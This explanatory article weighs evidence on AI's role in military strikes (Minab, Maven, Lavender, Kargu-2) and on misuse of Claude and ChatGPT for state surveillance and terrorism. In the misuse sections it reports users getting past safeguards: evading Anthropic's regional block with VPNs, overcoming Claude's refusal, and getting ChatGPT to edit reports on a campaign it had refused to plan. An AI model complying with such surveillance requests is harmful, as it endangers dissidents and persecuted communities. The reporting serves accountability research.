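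The restrictions continued after the reopening. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a November New York Times report that the Trump administration had put new pressure on satellite companies to withhold sharp images of war zones. By November 30, companies were withholding images of the war at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on December 2 that this was because American officials and members of Congress feared Iran would use the images to target US bases.

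Planet had given much the same reason in March. Fresh images can reveal where aircraft are parked and show an attacker which of its missiles hit, but they quickly lose that value. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran had its own sources. Bill Greer, who used to work for Planet's main American competitor and co-founded a non-profit satellite project, suspects that the government mainly wants to limit what Americans can see of the war.

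Nobody has proved that motive, but the government has shown little enthusiasm for outside investigation. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying about the school strike that open source "is not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

The government could also have ordered the companies to comply. Since 1992, every American satellite company has needed a federal licence. A provision in these licences, called shutter control, lets the government make a company withhold images for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a publisher, it is largely protected from a challenge under the First Amendment's guarantee of press freedom.

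As of May 2026 the government had never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. In 2020 the government changed the rules, promising to limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. The hold of April 2026 covered a whole region with no end date, but it was a request that companies accepted, so there was no formal order to test against that promise.

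### What investigators used instead

The easiest replacement is Copernicus, the European public satellite programme, whose images are free but much less detailed. A pixel from its main camera satellites covers an area at least ten metres across, so a hole in a school roof would be too small to see. Journalists have therefore mostly used Copernicus for large things. The New York Times mapped the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters found a suspected oil slick of dozens of square kilometres near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal.

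One group of Copernicus satellites, Sentinel-1, carries radar. The radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud and smoke. An intact building returns a similar echo each time the satellite passes. If the building collapses, the echo usually changes, and software can mark the places where the change is larger than normal. Bellingcat used a tool based on this data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

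A method that detects change can't by itself identify the cause. When Reuters analysed disturbed ground in Minab, the town cemetery also showed up strongly because workers had been digging graves there (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, Business Standard). An analyst without other evidence might have mistaken the cemetery for a second bomb site.

Newsrooms turned to companies outside the United States for sharper pictures. Airbus, in France, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer other images. A large newspaper can afford this, but a small human rights group that needs pictures of one site every day for a month probably can't. Foreign suppliers may also limit what they release, and Airbus declined to tell CJR its policy on releasing images of the region. Emily Tripp,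 the director of Airwars, worries that expensive images are becoming a condition for being believed.

The Washington Post used satellite images released by the Iranian government, which showed more than a hundred strikes on sites belonging to the United States and its partners. Because Iran had a motive to exaggerate, the Post's reporters laid each image over the latest high-resolution image available from Planet and compared it with lower-resolution ones from Europe's Copernicus satellites. To go undetected, any faked damage would also have had to match the Copernicus images. The comparison suggested that the Iranian images were genuine.

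The Post counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the US had acknowledged. Iran's images did not show ten of the structures, which reporters found in a separate search of older Planet images. The check is good evidence that the damage in Iran's images was real, but weaker evidence that the count is complete, because Iran chose what to publish and Planet's archive stopped in early March. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis.

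### Orders, intent and software

Investigators who looked at similar evidence disagreed about why the school was hit. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls’ school targeting likely ‘deliberate’* (2026) stressed that the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years. Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that an error was more likely and that planners might not have updated an old target list. An old wall and an accurate hit fit either explanation. The images can show what the planners could have known, but not what they believed or who gave the order. They also can't show what software the planners used, because a Tomahawk would leave the same hole whether an analyst or a program had proposed the coordinates.

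The evidence on these points has come from officials, most of them anonymous. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) summarises the New York Times report of March 11, which said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers had reportedly set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American official later told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the target developers had not learned of it.

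In public, the US government has admitted much less. President Trump first blamed "Iran or somebody else". On May 19, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress that the strike on the school "correlated with a US strike", but did not accept responsibility. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) records that Trump said in June it had not been done "on purpose". Later that month he said, "I don't think it was us." On October 8, Airwars still listed no deaths conceded by US forces. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

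The military investigation's findings reached Cooper's command in April, according to CNN. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported that the review blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg reported in mid-October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the nearly finished document private until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

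## How can anyone show that AI played a part in an attack?

Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished review partly blames too much reliance on AI for the Minab strike. That could mean, for example, that software proposed the school as a target, or that planners worked so fast with its help that they skipped a check. Someone who says AI played a part in an attack may be making any of four claims, which this table lists from easiest to hardest to prove.

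| Claim | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The military has the system | Contracts, budgets, trade records, wreckage |
| Campaign use | Its forces used the system in this war | Statements by officials, testimony from users |
| Target selection | The system helped to choose this target | Logs or files from this strike, testimony from people who worked on it |
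| Decisive effect | Without the system, the harm would not have happened | All of the above, and evidence of what planners would otherwise have done |

Outsiders can often establish that an army owns an AI system and has used it in a campaign, because armies like to advertise new technology. Evidence that the system helped select a particular target is usually in classified files. It is hardest to show that the system was decisive, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an ammunition depot has been on an army's paper target list for 20 years, and a program adds it to the list for the first day of a war. The program helped select the depot, but the planners would probably have bombed it anyway.

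Officials often say that a person made the final decision. That doesn't settle either of the last two claims, because an officer can approve a target that software proposed.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Google worked on it but left after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Palantir's current product, the Maven Smart System, also takes in satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications and shows them on one screen. A commander can pick a target there and choose the unit and weapon to strike it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

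Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and accounts of what it does there differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance. All three descriptions could be accurate if Claude reads the documents and other parts of Maven build the lists. Evidence that Maven proposed a target therefore does not show that Claude proposed it.

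No one can seriously dispute that the American military used AI in its Iran campaign. Senior officials have said that they relied on Maven, and Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. If so, Maven probably supported any given strike. But "supported" might mean only that Maven displayed a target that people had chosen years earlier, so we can't conclude from the figure that software chose the target.

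### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The United States has come closest to confirming AI's role in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student. On the night of February 2–3, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi. His family took two days to gather his remains.

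That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to find the night's targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." In 2025 the Defense Department accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as al-Rawi. His family had received a letter of condolence that did not mention the circumstances of the strike.

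Together, the two official statements suggest that an AI-assisted strike killed a civilian. When the reporters asked about this, a CENTCOM spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

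The first reply would be good evidence only if the investigators had looked for AI, which seems doubtful. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. An investigator can complete an assessment by checking whether a civilian died and whether an American bomb killed him, without asking how the car got on the list.

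The second reply is more believable but worse for accountability. If the military really cannot tell which of that night's strikes caused a death it has admitted, outsiders have little chance of doing so. But it may be able to find out and prefer not to. Moore's statement was also general, and doesn't establish that computer vision found every target.

AI's use in the campaign is therefore on the record for the night al-Rawi died. Its use in selecting the target is plausible but unproven, and there is no good evidence about whether its effect was decisive. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions, and Airwars notes that deserts like those of western Iraq can cause such a drop. These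 averages make a software error more plausible, but they can't show whether Maven misidentified one particular car. AI could also have been involved without a misidentification, since al-Rawi could have been standing near a target that the software had identified correctly.

Better records could show whether AI played a part in future attacks. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the military, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. The label came too late for al-Rawi's case, but if it stays with a target's file, an investigator with access to the file can see whether AI contributed to it.

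### An old record and a new system

The dispute about Minab concerns a much better-documented strike, but images of the site couldn't reveal how the school became a target.

The first detailed explanation was an outdated database. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had sent CENTCOM an entry for the building with a code that marked it as a military target. Officers were supposed to check older entries against newer imagery from the NGA, and it is unclear why nobody caught the mistake. The investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error.

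A 1999 airstrike in Belgrade supports them, because it shows that a chain of people can misidentify a target without help from a language model. The CIA used outdated maps to identify a building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three people.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, went further and blamed people rather than AI. They said the naval compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance and keep on a list CENTCOM has built over decades. Military lawyers review the list, and staff recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Maven's AI is mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, so it is unlikely to have been what found a fixed naval base.

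This is a good argument against the idea that software searched Iran and mistook a school for a barracks. It is weaker evidence about what happened to this target, because much of it describes what the military normally does. Albergotti also suggests that AI could have prevented the disaster by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. That may be true of a system set up to make those checks, but it isn't evidence of what Maven did with the DIA's record.

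Reports from the summer strengthened the database explanation. An analyst's 2019 note about the site was in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. A July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports that the site was later reviewed several times without anyone updating the database. The Decoder adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The mistake in the record was therefore older than both Claude and Maven's use in this war.

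### Ignored warnings

In July CNN reported that the targeting software had also alerted users that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. Three sources said senior commanders had bypassed these alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that two of the sources said the commanders had acted for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

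If this is right, at least one piece of software worked as intended, and people overrode it. But neither account identifies the platform as Maven. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, says in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo thinks Claude is unlikely to have been the main cause of the strike, but argues that failing to use those functions would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

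The most direct evidence that AI played a part in target selection came from Bloomberg in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

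This account fits the database explanation. An old record could have been the original mistake, which Maven then passed on to people who failed to question the result. The officials who spoke in March could then have been right that new technology didn't cause the error, even if it helped carry the error into a list of strikes.

All these accounts come mostly from anonymous people who may have an interest in whether AI is blamed. In March the Pentagon was promoting an "AI-first" strategy, so officials had a reason to protect the technology's reputation. By the autumn, some people involved may have preferred to blame software rather than commanders. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a person had made the final decision, but this was his personal assessment, and it is compatible with everything Bloomberg reported.

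### Did speed weaken the checks?

AI could also have contributed without making a mistake. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to make sure their targets are legitimate.

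The number of reviewers limits how long they can spend on each target. If a hypothetical military had to check 1,000 targets in eight hours, it would need 125 people to spend an hour on each target, but only about ten to spend five minutes on each. A military that uses faster software to manage with a smaller staff may leave reviewers too little time to notice the football pitch.

In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal researcher Natali Gbele argues that it is misleading to separate "human error" from AI when software has shaped what the humans see. A system can spread an old mistake quickly, and its users may trust the result more than they would trust a colleague, a tendency called automation bias. Gbele concludes that commanders have a duty to check the system as well as the target.

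The legal argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish what happened in Minab. The compound had probably been on a list for years, so planners had plenty of time to check it before the war. They also chose how many targets to strike on the first day, and commanders have rushed into wars without AI. Maven may have made that pace possible, but a slower campaign could still have begun by striking the same naval base based on the same outdated record.

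It therefore remains unproven that Maven had a decisive effect on the attack. The claim that it was used to select the target has some support from people involved in the review, although nobody has published the records. There is much stronger evidence that the old database entry led to the strike than that planners would have spared the school without Maven.

Comparing errors in strikes planned with and without Maven would help test the argument about speed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether the tools make things better or worse. But even a reliable comparison would give only an average, and Maven could have contributed to this mistake even if it reduces mistakes overall.

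### What the supplier knows

Anthropic cannot settle the question either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". In the same interview, he said the company's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and he thought it had been followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether its users followed the rule.

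Amodei may have been relying on assurances from the Pentagon or on its general policy. Either could justify some confidence that an officer approved the strike, but neither would show how much the officer relied on Claude or how carefully anyone checked its work. A supplier without access to the military's records is not a reliable source on a particular strike, even if it understands its own model well.

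The military has better evidence but has released little of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had a role. Cohen found that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Cohen also found that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published the investigation's findings.

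The published report would need to identify who or what first proposed the school as a target, when Maven added it to a list, which warnings appeared, and who dismissed them. A conclusion of "human error" alone would do little to show whether AI played a part. Bo suggests that militaries keep tamper-resistant logs of targeting decisions, which would make these facts easier to establish.

### Lavender in Gaza

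In Gaza, there is much more detailed evidence of how an army used software to choose people to target, but less evidence linking the software to individual deaths. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He had spoken to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting.

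They said that Lavender used machine learning to rate people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The system looked for features that resembled those of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and people who scored above it could become targets. At one point Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

According to the officers, the army approved broad use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked as militants. The real number could be quite different because the threshold changed. The army also did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not a count of deaths.

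Human review was reportedly brief, and the main check was often whether the target was a man. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", a remark Airwars also quotes. At that rate, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The officers also said that the army often bombed suspects at home, using another system that sent an alert when they arrived. In the first weeks, the army reportedly allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. Many of the people who died because of a Lavender rating may therefore never have had a high rating. But commanders set those limits, and even an accurate list would not have protected the families.

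The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a database exists but disagree about whether it makes predictions and whether officers treated the results as a list of people to kill.

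Other sources support some of the officers' account. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, an officer who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas squad commanders in 2021. His talk is hard to reconcile with the army's broad denial, but it does not establish how officers used Lavender after October 2023. Human Rights Watch also concluded in September 2024, based partly on material from the Israeli military, that Lavender uses machine learning to score people.

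In December 2024 a New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that an order issued on October 7, 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This is good evidence for what the six officers said about permitted deaths and makes them more credible in general. The Guardian's report on Lavender adds less because it used the same six witnesses. The 90 percent accuracy rate and the 20-second checks still rest mainly on their testimony.

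Despite the denial, the testimony is strong evidence that Lavender helped to select targets in the campaign as a whole. It is also better evidence than anything from Minab that AI had a decisive effect. The officers said that before the war the army had reserved this kind of targeting for senior militants, whom staff investigated at length. Without automation, the army would have struggled to produce tens of thousands of names so quickly, so some of the people it killed would probably never have been on a list.

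The investigation did not include a file matching named victims to their ratings, so a family whose house the army bombed can't tell from the testimony whether Lavender, an informant or an intercepted call led to the strike. Another AI system, the Gospel, might also have proposed the building itself, since the army uses it to suggest targets such as buildings. Investigators can rarely connect the software to a named victim in Gaza, whereas in Minab they know the victims' names but are unsure about the software.

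### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive, circles over an area and dives at a target. It became famous in 2021 as possibly the first weapon to hunt down people without human control. The claim came from a few sentences in a long report to the UN Security Council by its Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo.

The panel described fighting in 2020 between forces allied with the UN-recognised government in Tripoli and those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that the government's allies pursued Haftar's retreating troops with remotely operated combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other munitions. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

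The first of these statements does not specify which weapon hit which convoy. The second describes what the weapons could do, and a drone that can attack on its own may also let a person pick the target. The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or name anyone who died in one. Many news reports still treated the passage as evidence of the first autonomous killing.

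The chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, disputed that reading, telling Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had also advertised the drone's autonomous abilities, which weapons makers have reasons to exaggerate. Neither the advertising nor the denial is reliable evidence of how soldiers used the drones in Libya.

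The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, which was the panel's main concern because the delivery broke the embargo. It also supports the claim that the drone was used in the campaign, although the panel published little about individual attacks. It doesn't establish that software selected a target, let alone that anyone died who would have survived had a person been in control. As at Minab, wreckage alone would not help much. Investigators would need data from the drone's memory, a recording of its control signals, or an operator willing to describe the attack.

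## What do AI companies' own reports of misuse reveal?

Anthropic says it doesn't know exactly how the American military used Claude in Iran, but it can see much more of what ordinary subscribers do. Claude and ChatGPT normally run on servers that receive everything a user types or uploads. If a police officer asks either one to repair a program for tracking dissidents, the company may be able to read the request, the program and sometimes the names of the people under surveillance. Outsiders have usually needed a leak or a copy of the software to see anything similar.

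A single request may not show whether someone is misusing a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that translating a text or modifying code can be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so the company's investigators look for patterns of behaviour. Some users also reveal who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around the company's block on Iran, then repeatedly mentioned their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude.

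### Surveillance work on Claude

Anthropic published that report on September 10, 2026. Its surveillance chapter covers operations the company says it disrupted between January and July. The one with the widest reach was in Mali, where one subscriber, probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic says the platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Its features include recognising people by voice when they change SIM cards, flagging anyone who uses encryption, and inferring secret meetings.

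Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid this requirement. An intelligence officer can enter a phone number and get a dossier written by a language model without having to provide a warrant. Claude helped write the software, but the finished platform uses models on local computers. Anthropic could therefore ban the consultant but not switch off the platform.

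The chapter also cites Human Rights Watch and the US State Department on Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. It doesn't connect any of those cases to Lakana 360, and the Human Rights Watch article, from February 2025, may predate the platform.

In Iran, two linked units used 16 Claude accounts. One of them claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and the results named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested the identities of social media users. Anthropic has high confidence that both units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies.

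Both units fed data into a central system called Arman. Its file on each person included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". Entries under that tab might link a profile to an arrest, but Anthropic has not published any.

Three users in China worked on what the authorities call "stability maintenance", meaning the suppression of unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit had Claude query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The third user got around Claude's initial refusal and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements.

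Anthropic calls this third user a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another. The difference matters because a student might have made the list for coursework, while a working analyst's list might have gone straight to officers. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the ten people.

The evidence of contact with real targets is better in a case from Syria. A Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people there to inform on Uyghur armed units, and Claude translated their replies during the conversations. The user also looked for people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself. A company can usually be much surer of what a user asked its model to do than of who the user was working for.

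The chapter's introduction is less precise than its case studies. It describes the Iranian tweets as "hundreds of thousands" of posts. It also says that a Chinese religious affairs unit with many teams of analysts has shrunk to one office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeated that claim. But the case study describes only one operator doing what would have been a team's work, and does not state that the unit ever had more staff.

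Anthropic also observes that nearly all the operators targeted communities that their governments had long persecuted. AI probably made this surveillance cheaper and extended it to more people, but many of the better-known targets would have been watched anyway.

### Secret reports in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. In October 2025 it described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, that had asked ChatGPT to draft proposals for large systems to monitor social media. OpenAI thought the users were acting on their own rather than working on institutional projects. Like a police tender, a proposal is evidence only of intent.

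OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. According to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026), operators posed as American immigration officials and told a dissident in the United States that their public statements were illegal. Taiwan News reports that the user also described the arrest of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet.

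ChatGPT's role in the operation was mostly clerical. In October 2025 the user asked it to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the refusal had evidently not stopped it. The operation also ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. The case is therefore better evidence of repression than of harm caused by ChatGPT.

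People who write status reports can exaggerate, since their readers may decide their budget. OpenAI checked this report by searching the internet for a hashtag that the user claimed the campaign had launched, and found it on posts attacking Takaichi on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. This is good evidence that the campaign was real. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, which suggests that the campaign had little effect, though the platforms had already removed many of the accounts. An arrest inside China is much harder to check from abroad than a hashtag.

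The same habit exposed another influence operation a few months later. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to write and edit internal work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection.

### Were the targets warned?

Anthropic says it shared information with other companies and the authorities where appropriate. The surveillance chapter of its report doesn't mention warning the people in the dossiers. Some of them may have learned they were targets from the report, which names the exile outlet Uyghur Post, among others. But the report came out between about six weeks and eight months after Anthropic disrupted the operations, and a private citizen would struggle to recognise their own case in it.

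Three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, responded on October 12 in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). They urged the leading AI companies to do more to stop repressive governments from using their models against people abroad. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an account by the anoni.net community, they want companies to treat transnational repression as a separate threat category, with standardised reporting, and to warn the communities affected.

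Google and Apple already notify their own customers when state-backed attackers target them. But a Uyghur journalist profiled with Claude may never have had a Claude account, so Anthropic may have no obvious way to reach them. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand. That could work for the organisers of a march in Vancouver, but it would be far riskier for the ten people in China, because a message from an American company about police surveillance could get them into trouble.

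The researchers want companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including data that point to who was responsible. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the anoni.net article, gives their reason: digital repression has sometimes escalated into physical harm and led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. If a company has deleted the prompts by then, no court can obtain them. The researchers accept that what companies should keep depends on local law and is still in dispute. Anthropic's report does not specify what the company kept from the surveillance cases. Keeping everything would also be risky, because the logs may contain the dossiers and a breach could expose the victims a second time.

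They propose detecting misuse by looking for a combination of tasks, such as monitoring social media, locating people, inferring their politics and profiling their weaknesses. That should work better than searching for words like "dissident". However, human rights investigators also monitor social media and work out where people were, so a crude filter could block them. The search for weaknesses is probably the best way to distinguish misuse from human rights work.

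As of November 8, the anoni.net community had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### What the companies leave out

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. A police station that uses a chatbot every day for routine but effective surveillance might not meet that standard. The number of published cases therefore doesn't show how common misuse is or whether it is growing.

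Outsiders also can't read the logs. They get a summary and some technical details, such as the domain names or account handles an operation used. Every case in the Citizen Lab commentary comes from Anthropic's report, so the commentary isn't a second source.

Readers can occasionally check a company's report against outside evidence. Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The platform closely resembled one in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in 2023. The resemblance makes it more likely that Anthropic identified the right company. But the project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages described in the brochure, such as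 breaking into phones, against real targets.

Companies have commercial reasons to present themselves as vigilant and their rivals as dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying its models in the same report. But Anthropic also admits that in one of the Chinese cases Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. A company has little reason to invent such a failure, so these admissions are among the more credible parts of the report.

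None of the surveillance cases involves an American agency, but one could have used Claude for surveillance without appearing in the report. The report covers people who broke Anthropic's rules, and an agency with a contract may have permission for work that would get another user banned.

The largest gap in company reports is probably misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developers normally don't see the prompts, so they have no account to ban and nothing to report. A security service that can run its own model has good reason to use it for its most sensitive work. Company reports therefore probably overrepresent users who are careless or who want the best American models enough to risk detection.

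### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Researchers can also learn how people misuse AI by asking them. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, asked former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in Nigeria. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives the study's publication date as July 10, 2026.

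They described using AI to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, avoid detection and review missions afterwards. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that both of the movement's main factions used several commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Earlier analysts had mostly thought that jihadist groups were slow to adopt AI.

Few researchers could have obtained these accounts. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade but said, in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. The interviews, held in 2025 and 2026, covered who had introduced the fighters to AI and how they used it day to day. A company's logs are unlikely to contain much of this information, particularly if several fighters shared one phone or the person typing never mentioned the group.

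Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave some chance to notice stories that changed. If members of rival factions gave the same account, they would also be unlikely to have made it up together. But former fighters may misremember, play down their own part in attacks or tell a researcher what they think is interesting. People who left may differ from those who stayed, and interviews with 27 people can't show how many of the group's members use AI.

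It is harder still to tell whether AI made the attacks deadlier. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one former fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." That is good evidence of why he valued AI, but he may not have known how often its advice was wrong, or whether an experienced bomb-maker would have told him the same thing.

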